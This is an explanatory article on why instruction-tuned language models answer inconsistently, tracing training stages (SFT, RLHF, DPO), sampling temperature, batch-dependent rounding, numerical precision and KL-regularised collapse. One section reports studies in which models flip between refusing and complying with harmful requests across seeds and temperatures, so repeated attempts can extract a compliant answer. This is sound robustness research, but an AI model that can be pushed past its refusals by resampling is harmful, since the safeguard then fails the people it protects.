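# Why instruction-tuned language models give inconsistent answers: training effects and decoding randomness

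## How an instruction-tuned model is trained and how it chooses an answer

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on instruction-tuned models, which are language models that developers have trained further to follow requests. If you ask one of these assistants the same question twice, it can give different answers, which sometimes contradict each other.

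Common explanations for inconsistent answers involve the people who rated answers during training, the reward model (a second program that imitates those ratings), or the random draw that picks the words of each answer. Choosing among them is hard partly because they address different questions, namely why two particular answers differ and why a model's answers vary as much as they do. A cause can matter a great deal for one and not at all for the other. Following a single user question from raw text to printed answer shows why. Suppose a user types "Is it rude to recline your seat on a plane?" and wants a yes or a no.

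### From raw text to a base model

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such process in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up phases on selected text took about 47 days on a large cluster, and all later stages took about nine days.

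Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the internet. The seat question might likewise lead to another question about manners, or to an argument on a forum. The pretraining text presumably contains people who defend reclining and people who can't stand it, and the model's probabilities reflect both.

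### Example answers, comparisons and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training rule as pretraining but different text. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the recipe that became the standard reference. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers to write example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, the model replies to the seat question. The way the example answers open will influence whether its reply opens with a firm verdict or with "it depends".

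People often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so the next step asks labellers to compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. On the seat question, one labeller might rank "No, seats recline for a reason" first, while another might prefer "Yes, unless you ask first". Their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) account for such disagreement by modelling feedback as dependent on the person, the answers shown and random noise.

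A reward model then learns from the pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The size of the gap represents how likely a labeller is to prefer one answer over the other. If labellers split evenly over the seat question, a well-fitted reward model gives the two verdicts nearly equal scores, but it scores "no" much higher if nearly all of them prefer it.

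The last step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for the RL step, and the labellers' earlier comparisons influenced this step only through the reward model.

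### Recipes without a reward model, and without labellers

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same labellers' comparisons can train the language model directly. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the model most on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order.

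RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also removes the need for labellers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model has trained on, defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer. This suits school mathematics, or instructions where a program can check that the model followed them. No rule can check whether reclining is rude, so if RLVR changes the answer to the seat question, it does so as a side effect of training on other things.

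Even comparisons no longer need to come from people. For most of their preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, assuming the large model's answer was better. A GPT model judged other pairs. Their chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, then DPO on about 260,000, then RL. During RL, another language model graded its replies in general conversation. Human preferences presumably still influence such a model indirectly, through the training of the models that judge its answers.

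Training recipes have since become more complex. Lambert writes that in 2026 developers often train several specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, a Chinese model) and then merge their skills into a final one. He also notes that the makers of the leading models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders therefore don't know how much labelling those models involved, which makes it hard to judge whether the labellers are to blame for inconsistent answers.

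### From scores to words

Once training ends, the weights stay put. The user's question goes in as tokens, and the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores and their order stay the same at every temperature, but the top token's probability falls from 0.869 at T = 0.5 to 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2.

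Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and most software does this when the temperature is set to zero. Sampling instead picks a token at random, with each token's chance of being picked equal to its probability. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

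Always choosing the most probable text can lead to repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tried something close to this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got the name of a Mexican university over and over. Drawing from the full vocabulary produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. Their remedy, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token from that set.

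The random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a sampling seed. With the same seed, weights, prompt and settings, and with arithmetic that comes out identically, a sampled answer repeats word for word. Chat services usually start each request with a new seed. (Greedy decoding makes no draw at all, although small numerical differences on a provider's servers can still tip a near-tie between two tokens.)

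A full reply takes many draws, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so two replies that differ at the fifth word may remain different from then on. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just twenty tokens. Most differences among replies are harmless differences in phrasing. The important quantity for the seat question is the answer distribution, here the total probability of all replies that amount to "yes" against the total for all those that amount to "no". A single draw may decide the verdict if the reply starts with it, but if the model first writes out some reasoning, the verdict depends on every token drawn before it.

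### Three kinds of variation

People use "inconsistent" for at least three different things, which call for different experiments.

Run-to-run variation occurs when a model with the same weights gives different answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variance in creative output among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling from one model. Repeated sampling accounted for 10.56% to 33.70% of the variance. The tasks were open-ended, so one would expect chance to have a large effect.

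Rewording variation occurs when a model with the same weights gives different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. Rewording a question as "Is it bad manners to tilt your seat back on a flight?" changes the input tokens, and therefore the scores the model computes, before any random draw takes place. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as invented respondents and found its answers far too uniform. When they varied the phrasing and the order of the options from call to call, the answers became more varied and the gap to the real survey results shrank by 21%.

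Training-run variation is the difference in answers between models trained by the same recipe with different training seeds. A training seed fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the same instruction data with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases. The bias scores varied moderately between seeds, a little more than scores on a test of general knowledge did.

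If a user repeats a question within a minute and gets a different answer, the cause is probably run-to-run variation. After a month, the answer may differ because the provider has replaced the model with one that has different weights.

### Why two answers differ, and why answers vary as much as they do

If the model answers the seat question "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, two independent runs with the same weights and prompt have a 48% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.6 × 0.4, since either run could give the "yes"). If further training raises the probability of "yes" to 0.98, the chance of disagreement falls to about 4% (2 × 0.98 × 0.02).

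When two runs of either model disagree, the random draw causes the difference, because both runs use the same weights and so share the same training data, labellers' comparisons and reward model. If the software's random number is 0.35 in one run and 0.81 in the other, the model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 answers "yes" and then "no". This is true however much the labellers disagreed about aeroplane seats, because the noise in their feedback affected the weights during training, and every later run uses those same weights.

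The draw works the same way in both models, so it can't explain the drop from 48% to 4%. In this example, training changed the probabilities. Whether labellers were responsible depends on which part of training caused the drop, because SFT on confident example answers could have the same effect as a reward model that gives "yes" a much higher score.

The 0.6 also does not mean that 60% of the labellers hold that view. Developers generally do not want a model to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to recognise the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. Training toward preferred answers is meant to keep the model from repeating claims in proportion to how often people make them. But this training can also make the misconception more frequent, and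 a model that asserts it in 98% of its replies is very consistent but wrong.

Jang and colleagues found real cases of both halves of the example. They gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a survey question and an invented respondent, repeating each one 50 times at a temperature of 1. All 50 answers were identical for 57% of the combinations and varied for the rest. Because the temperature was the same throughout, it cannot by itself explain why some combinations produced a single answer and others several. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers must also have differed between combinations.

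In another experiment, they kept the prompts the same and changed the weights. They took the difference between the weights of Qwen2.5, an open model, before and after instruction tuning, and added it to the base model in increasing proportions. The probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. On a yes/no question, that would reduce the chance that two sampled answers disagree from 48% to about 10%. The prompts asked the model to pick at random from a stated distribution, so a narrower spread of answers was an error, but it could be an improvement for a question with one right answer.

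Decoding settings also affect how often answers disagree. For a one-token answer the softmax makes this easy to work out, because a temperature of T raises the odds of "yes" against "no" to the power 1/T:

| Temperature | Disagreement if "yes" has 0.6 at T = 1 | Disagreement if "yes" has 0.98 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 48% | 4% |
| 2 | 49% | 22% |

Top-p sampling can have a more abrupt effect. With p set to 0.95, the model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 can no longer produce "no", so its answer never varies. The model that gives "yes" 0.6 can still produce both answers, and they differ as often as before.

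So a low rate of disagreement can come from either training or decoding. At a temperature of about 0.1, the model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 also answers "yes" about 98% of the time. Someone who sees only the answers cannot distinguish it from the model that reached 0.98 through training. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to vary either the weights or the decoding while holding the other fixed.

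## Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary only the decoding

The most direct way to measure how much decoding contributes to inconsistent answers is to keep the model's weights fixed, send the same prompt many times and change one setting. Researchers have varied the sampling seed, the temperature, the number of requests a server handles at once and the precision of its arithmetic in this way.

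### Changing the sampling seed and the temperature

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request will refuse it again. The test used 876 requests from two standard collections of harmful prompts and four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial help and full compliance.

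Over the 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers from more than one of these categories, depending on the model, with an average of 24.9%. Many of the switches were milder than a change from refusal to compliance, such as a change from a flat refusal to a hedged, partial answer. The average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal.

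Counting the requests that get inconsistent answers over 20 runs also overstates how often someone who asks twice would get two different answers. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that 20 runs include at least one compliant answer, but two runs disagree only 9.5% of the time. Larsen also reports how often answers match the most common category for their request, and those scores imply that two runs at a temperature of 1 disagree on roughly one request in ten.

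Pooling the four temperatures mixes two causes, so Larsen also counted switches among the five seeds at each temperature separately:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Raising the temperature made every model less stable, but by very different amounts. Llama's rate of switching between refusing and complying more than quadrupled between temperatures of 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's rose by about half and levelled off early. At a temperature of 1, Llama gave inconsistent responses to almost twice as many requests as Gemma. Both models ran with the same settings, so the difference must come from the probabilities they gave to refusing and complying.

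Consistency varied even more between requests than between models. Larsen grouped the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell into the same category. For Llama, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen suggests that safety training gives the model clear guidance on self-harm but not on copyright. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because it didn't vary Llama's training.

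Models also become less consistent at higher temperatures on questions with one right answer. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question on a multiple-choice general-knowledge test ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers gave the same letter. Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 50% at a temperature of 1. Over the same range, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 98% to 94%.

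The small model's average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%. Answers to individual questions flipped between right and wrong from one run to the next, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a benchmark score can hide a lot of inconsistency. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Mixtral 8x7B, another of the larger models, gave the same wrong letter at least nine times out of ten on 29% of the questions, regardless of temperature.

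### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Larsen's five runs at temperature zero matched exactly on 73.4% of requests for Llama and only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5, although greedy decoding would be expected to produce the same output every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces such differences to the way computers add numbers.

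Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The company's engineers shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added it up each time, and got 102 different totals.

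A language model computes its token scores from sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing. Servers group requests into batches to make better use of the graphics chip (GPU), whose many cores work in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. Both methods add the same numbers but round at different points.

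The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user who repeats a question can't control or see. Engineers call software batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on the batch size, and the standard software for running language models isn't.

The rounding usually makes no visible difference, because the top token is far enough ahead to stay on top. But when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which two greedy runs had produced identical text up to some point. In one run, the next token was "know" with a probability of 49.75%, ahead of "have" with 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two runs continued from different text.

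Such flips are rare at any single token. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five models, and many of those steps were near-ties. But if each token has a 0.3% chance of flipping, independently of the rest, a 300-token answer has about a 59% chance of at least one flip.

### A thousand greedy runs of one prompt

To test how much greedy runs can differ, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

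All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, and many of the later differences may be equally harmless. The count of 80 covers every change in wording, so it does not measure how often the answers contradicted each other.

The engineers then rewrote the model's three operations that involve long sums, so that each adds its terms in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. Because the weights, prompt and temperature were unchanged, this is strong evidence that batch size had caused the variation.

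Fixed ordering slows the model down because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving one operation reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took. *MarginGate* describes a method that reduces the slowdown by recomputing a step with fixed ordering only when the top two tokens have similar scores.

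A single prompt can't show how often batching changes a model's answer, and attempts to count divergent answers have given unstable results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B, by itself and in several batches. The answer changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. When Verma repeated the whole series five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer throughout, but Qwen3-14B, a model of similar design, gave two answers.

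### Why random thread order is an incomplete explanation

A popular explanation is that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds up their results in a different order each time. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, in which thread scheduling determines the order of a sum.

Rounding is part of the explanation, but thread timing typically is not. If thread timing were the cause, repeating a calculation would give varying results even on a machine with no other users. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time, although the chip ran many threads at once. Finishing order matters only for atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Some GPU programs use atomic adds, but a language model typically needs none to compute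 its token scores.

A control experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports the same conclusion. Before testing batching, they ran the texts through the model one at a time, twice each. The model chose the same tokens both times in every valid run, so batching caused the changes that appeared in batches. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics, as one would expect if the software added numbers in the same order for all three.

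Random timing would be hard to control, but the software can be rewritten so that the order of arithmetic operations no longer depends on batch size. This dependence is not specific to GPUs, and Thinking Machines Lab expects the same variation from services that run on other kinds of chip.

Like batch size, the program used to compute attention can change the order of addition. Attention is the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Verma switched between two widely used attention programs that do the same mathematics in a different sequence. On 256 school mathematics problems, with greedy decoding, the switch changed the text of 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers, whereas repeated runs with one program differed by less than 1%. The share of correct answers changed far less, from 90.2% to 92.6%, and a difference of that size on 256 problems doesn't show that either program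 is better.

### How numerical precision changes the picture

If rounding causes the variation, keeping more digits should reduce it. Models usually run in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits and uses 7 of them for the digits after the first. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses 10 for those digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 uses 23.

Yuan and colleagues tested all three formats with greedy decoding. They ran four models under 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged between at least two of the setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

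The model's accuracy on those problems varied much less than its wording, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across setups in BF16. On a harder competition test, the standard deviation was about 9 points, but that test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. In FP32, accuracy on the competition test was the same in all 12 setups. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, accuracy on that test varied by less than 2 points even in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's larger variation to the length of its reasoning, which gives small errors more chances to affect the answer, and to smaller gaps in probability between the top two tokens.

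These setups differ in hardware as well as batch size, so a user of one unchanged server should expect a figure below 90%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested batching alone, on a single GPU with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Moving from single requests to batches of 32 changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 steps in BF16, at 45 in FP16 and at none in FP32. The smallest change they could detect in the gap between the top two scores was exactly eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected from BF16's three fewer binary digits of precision (2³ = 8).

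Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with LayerCast, and it needed 34% less memory than full FP32.

Researchers disagree about whether large or small batches cause more noise. Yuan and colleagues measured larger fluctuations with small batches. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that the fluctuations grew with batch size on every chip tested. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw almost no trend between batches of 2 and 64.

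The effect of batching may not follow a general rule. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens. It did affect texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16, but not in batches of 32. The software chooses its method of addition according to the exact dimensions of the calculation, so a trend measured on one setup may reverse on another.

### Why tokens with middling probability vary most

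Fu and colleagues measured numerical noise in the token probabilities themselves, whereas most studies compare finished texts. They recorded the probabilities over 50 runs in which the test question shared its batch with other, randomly chosen questions. They used four models of 8 to 12 billion weights and four types of chip, including one from Huawei. Across all the models and chips, probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated noticeably.

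The scores behind the probabilities showed no such pattern and wobbled by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens. The difference arises when the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the gap between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

Numerical noise changes p most when p is near 0.5, because a small change in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If rounding increases the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, whereas a probability of 0.99 rises to 0.991.

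Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding noise will also matter at temperatures above zero, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. It does, but the random draw has a much larger effect on whether a model gives the same answer twice. Suppose a model answers the question about reclining a plane seat with a single token, and rounding moves the probability of "yes" from 0.60 in one run to 0.62 in the next. If each run uses a fresh random number, the two answers disagree about 48% of the time, with or without the noise. If both runs use the same random number, they disagree only when that number falls between 0.60 and 0.62, which happens 2% of the time.

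That comparison suggests separating the two causes by fixing the sampling seed. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking whether a provider is running the model it claims to run, has a second party repeat the generation with the same seed. Both runs then use the same random numbers, so any mismatch in tokens must come from differences in the computed scores. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed can't remove those differences and that removing them requires batch-invariant software.

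Under greedy decoding, the seat question would almost always get the same answer. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 test, 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no larger than 0.375. But if the model reasons at length before its verdict, an early flip between two nearly tied tokens can change the reasoning that follows.

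### What numerical noise does to actual decisions

Much of the variation at temperature zero is in wording. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) looked for cases where batching alone turned a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Across three models with deterministic settings, an automatic scorer flagged changed decisions in 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the capability tests. Reviewers read 63 of the candidate cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had misclassified.

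Larsen's rates at temperature zero are much higher, averaging 7.8%. They count any change among three categories over five runs, and they also include inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that sorted the answers. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but Haiku put those identical answers into different categories for 9 of the requests. Larsen could not run this check on two of the four models, so how much of the 7.8% reflects real changes in behaviour is unknown.

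Making a service repeatable can also hide uncertainty. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should not aim for identical answers by default, since a single greedy answer does not show what else the model might have produced. Larsen's data support the concern. At least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs, and a user would need about two attempts to get a compliant answer from the typical pair in this group. A tester who tried each request once would miss many of these pairs.

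This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer. It is a weaker argument against batch-invariant software, because developers who use it can still sample at a temperature above zero with many seeds. The answers will vary with the seed, but each will be repeatable.

### Can training make a model less sensitive to the noise?

When the model and prompt are fixed, answers can differ between runs only if the random draws or the computed scores differ. When engineers removed both differences in the Feynman test, the variation disappeared. The experiments so far make other sources of variation unlikely. Labellers and the reward model could have affected the answers only through the weights, which were set during training.

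But these experiments all take the model's probabilities as given, so they can't show how training produced them. Two models could both answer the seat question "yes" with probability 0.6, one because its pretraining text was divided and the other because its labellers were. They would respond in the same way to every change of seed, temperature, batch size or precision. Comparing Gemma with Llama doesn't identify the cause either, because the two differ in size, pretraining text and every later stage of training.

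In November 2026, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did change the weights. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to produce fewer near-ties, so that batching would change fewer tokens.

Their method adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the example answer, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest token scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the top score leads by at least m; otherwise, training pushes the two scores apart. The researchers set m to twice the noise level that 99.9% of their measurements stayed within, so that noise of that size could lower the top score and raise the second without changing their order.

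The penalty applies to whichever token the model already prefers, whether or not it is correct. An earlier version rewarded the correct token for being ahead, which backfired because it often raised a correct token from far down the ranking to just behind the leader, creating new near-ties.

In one of the researchers' tests, ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty reduced token flips by 22%, because a model predicts a type of text with more confidence after training on it. The researchers therefore compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning instead of with the model before fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, adding the penalty reduced flips by a further 35%, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between single requests and batches of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%.

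The model's accuracy in mathematics also fell slightly, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller values of m reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips. The remaining flips were no harder to trigger, because the rounding errors were as large as before training and some near-ties remained. A developer who needs identical answers every time would still need batch-invariant software or a check for near-ties.

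So training can change how often numerical noise alters an answer by changing the model's probabilities. This experiment used no labellers to compare answers and no reward model, so a model can become more consistent without either. The experiment doesn't show whether preference training has the same effect or a weaker one. The fine-tuned models all had fewer than half a billion weights, and some older model families gained nothing from the penalty. The benefit was also specific to the training material, since the model trained on mathematics was no more consistent when it wrote code.

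## What theory predicts about training and the spread of answers

The mathematics of preference training shows how labellers' choices might have shaped a model's answer probabilities, first through the reward model and then through the model that answers. The calculation assumes that training reaches its goal exactly, which real training doesn't, but this ideal case shows what the usual training objective rewards.

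### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns choices between pairs into scores. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability P that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, which is r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose 70% of labellers prefer the reply that reclining a plane seat is rude ("yes") and 30% prefer the reply that it isn't ("no"). The gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2.

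When labellers unanimously prefer one answer, no finite gap between the two answers' scores fits best, because widening the gap always improves the fit. The gap the reward model learns then depends on when its training stops. If only one labeller judges each pair, every pair looks unanimous, and the reward model can learn a 70/30 split in preferences only by averaging over similar pairs.

A 70/30 split can also have different causes. Each labeller may be torn but lean towards "yes", or 70% of them may always say "yes" and the rest never. Or they may picture different flights, so that those who think of a short daytime hop say "yes" and those who think of a night flight say "no". *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term hidden context for such influences, which affect the labellers' choices but are missing from the training data. The gap is 0.85 in all three cases, so the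 score does not indicate which one produced it. If the labellers had different flights in mind, the best reply would ask the user about the flight instead of answering "yes" or "no".

### From the reward gap to answer probabilities

The RL step penalizes the model for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, then averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the new model's own answers. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and a larger β penalizes the same drift more heavily.

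With two possible answers, let q be the starting probability of "yes" and p its probability after training. Training then tries to maximise

J(p) = p·r_yes + (1 − p)·r_no − β [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + (r_yes − r_no) / β

Ideal training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards, r. For any number of answers, each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). DPO has the same optimum.

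Take two answers that start out equally likely, and the gap of 0.85 from the 70/30 split. At β = 1 the odds become 7/3, so the model says "yes" 70% of the time and reproduces the labellers' split. At β = 0.1 the odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1. The table gives the chance that two runs of the trained model reach different verdicts, for this split and two others:

| Labellers' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
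|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| 70/30 | 42% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 95/5 | 10% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The same disagreement among labellers can therefore produce a varied model or a nearly deterministic one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, warn that a slight majority among labellers can become a strong preference in the model, as the 51/49 split does in the table at β = 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning ideally reproduces the mix of example answers without amplifying the majority, so if 70% of the example answers are "yes", the model answers "yes" 70% of the time.

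Even at β = 1, the model matches the labellers only if the two answers start equally likely. If "yes" starts at a probability of 0.6, its odds become 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5 and its probability ends at 0.78. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a bias of the KL penalty, calls the extreme case preference collapse, and proposes a different penalty meant to make the model match the labellers' preferences.

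Training can make a model's answers less consistent when labellers prefer a different answer from the one the model already favours. Suppose the starting model says "yes" with probability 0.9 and 70% of labellers prefer "no". Two runs of the starting model disagree 18% of the time. After ideal training at β = 1, two runs of the trained model disagree 33% of the time, and at β ≈ 0.39 the two answers are equally likely. The model settles on "no" only when β is smaller still, which weakens the pull towards the starting model. At β = 0.1, two runs disagree 0.4% of the time.

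GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested this crossover in a toy system with 100 possible outputs. Two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, but the one with the lower reward started out about 6.7 times as likely. The formula gives a crossover at β ≈ 0.132. In the experiment, the higher-reward output became the more likely of the two when β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10.

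### Why common settings favour a single answer

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. A more common explanation is that something goes wrong in training, such as too little exploration or a poor algorithm. In their example, β is 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, and two answers start out equally likely. A reward difference of 0.1 then makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power would only bring the model closer to that result.

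*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer that had one to begin with. This result and the seemingly opposite one from GX-Chen and colleagues are both correct, because they define collapse differently. GX-Chen and colleagues call a model diverse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. Their definition is more useful for someone who repeats a question, because that person will almost never see an answer with a probability of 1 in 4,785, even though it is still possible.

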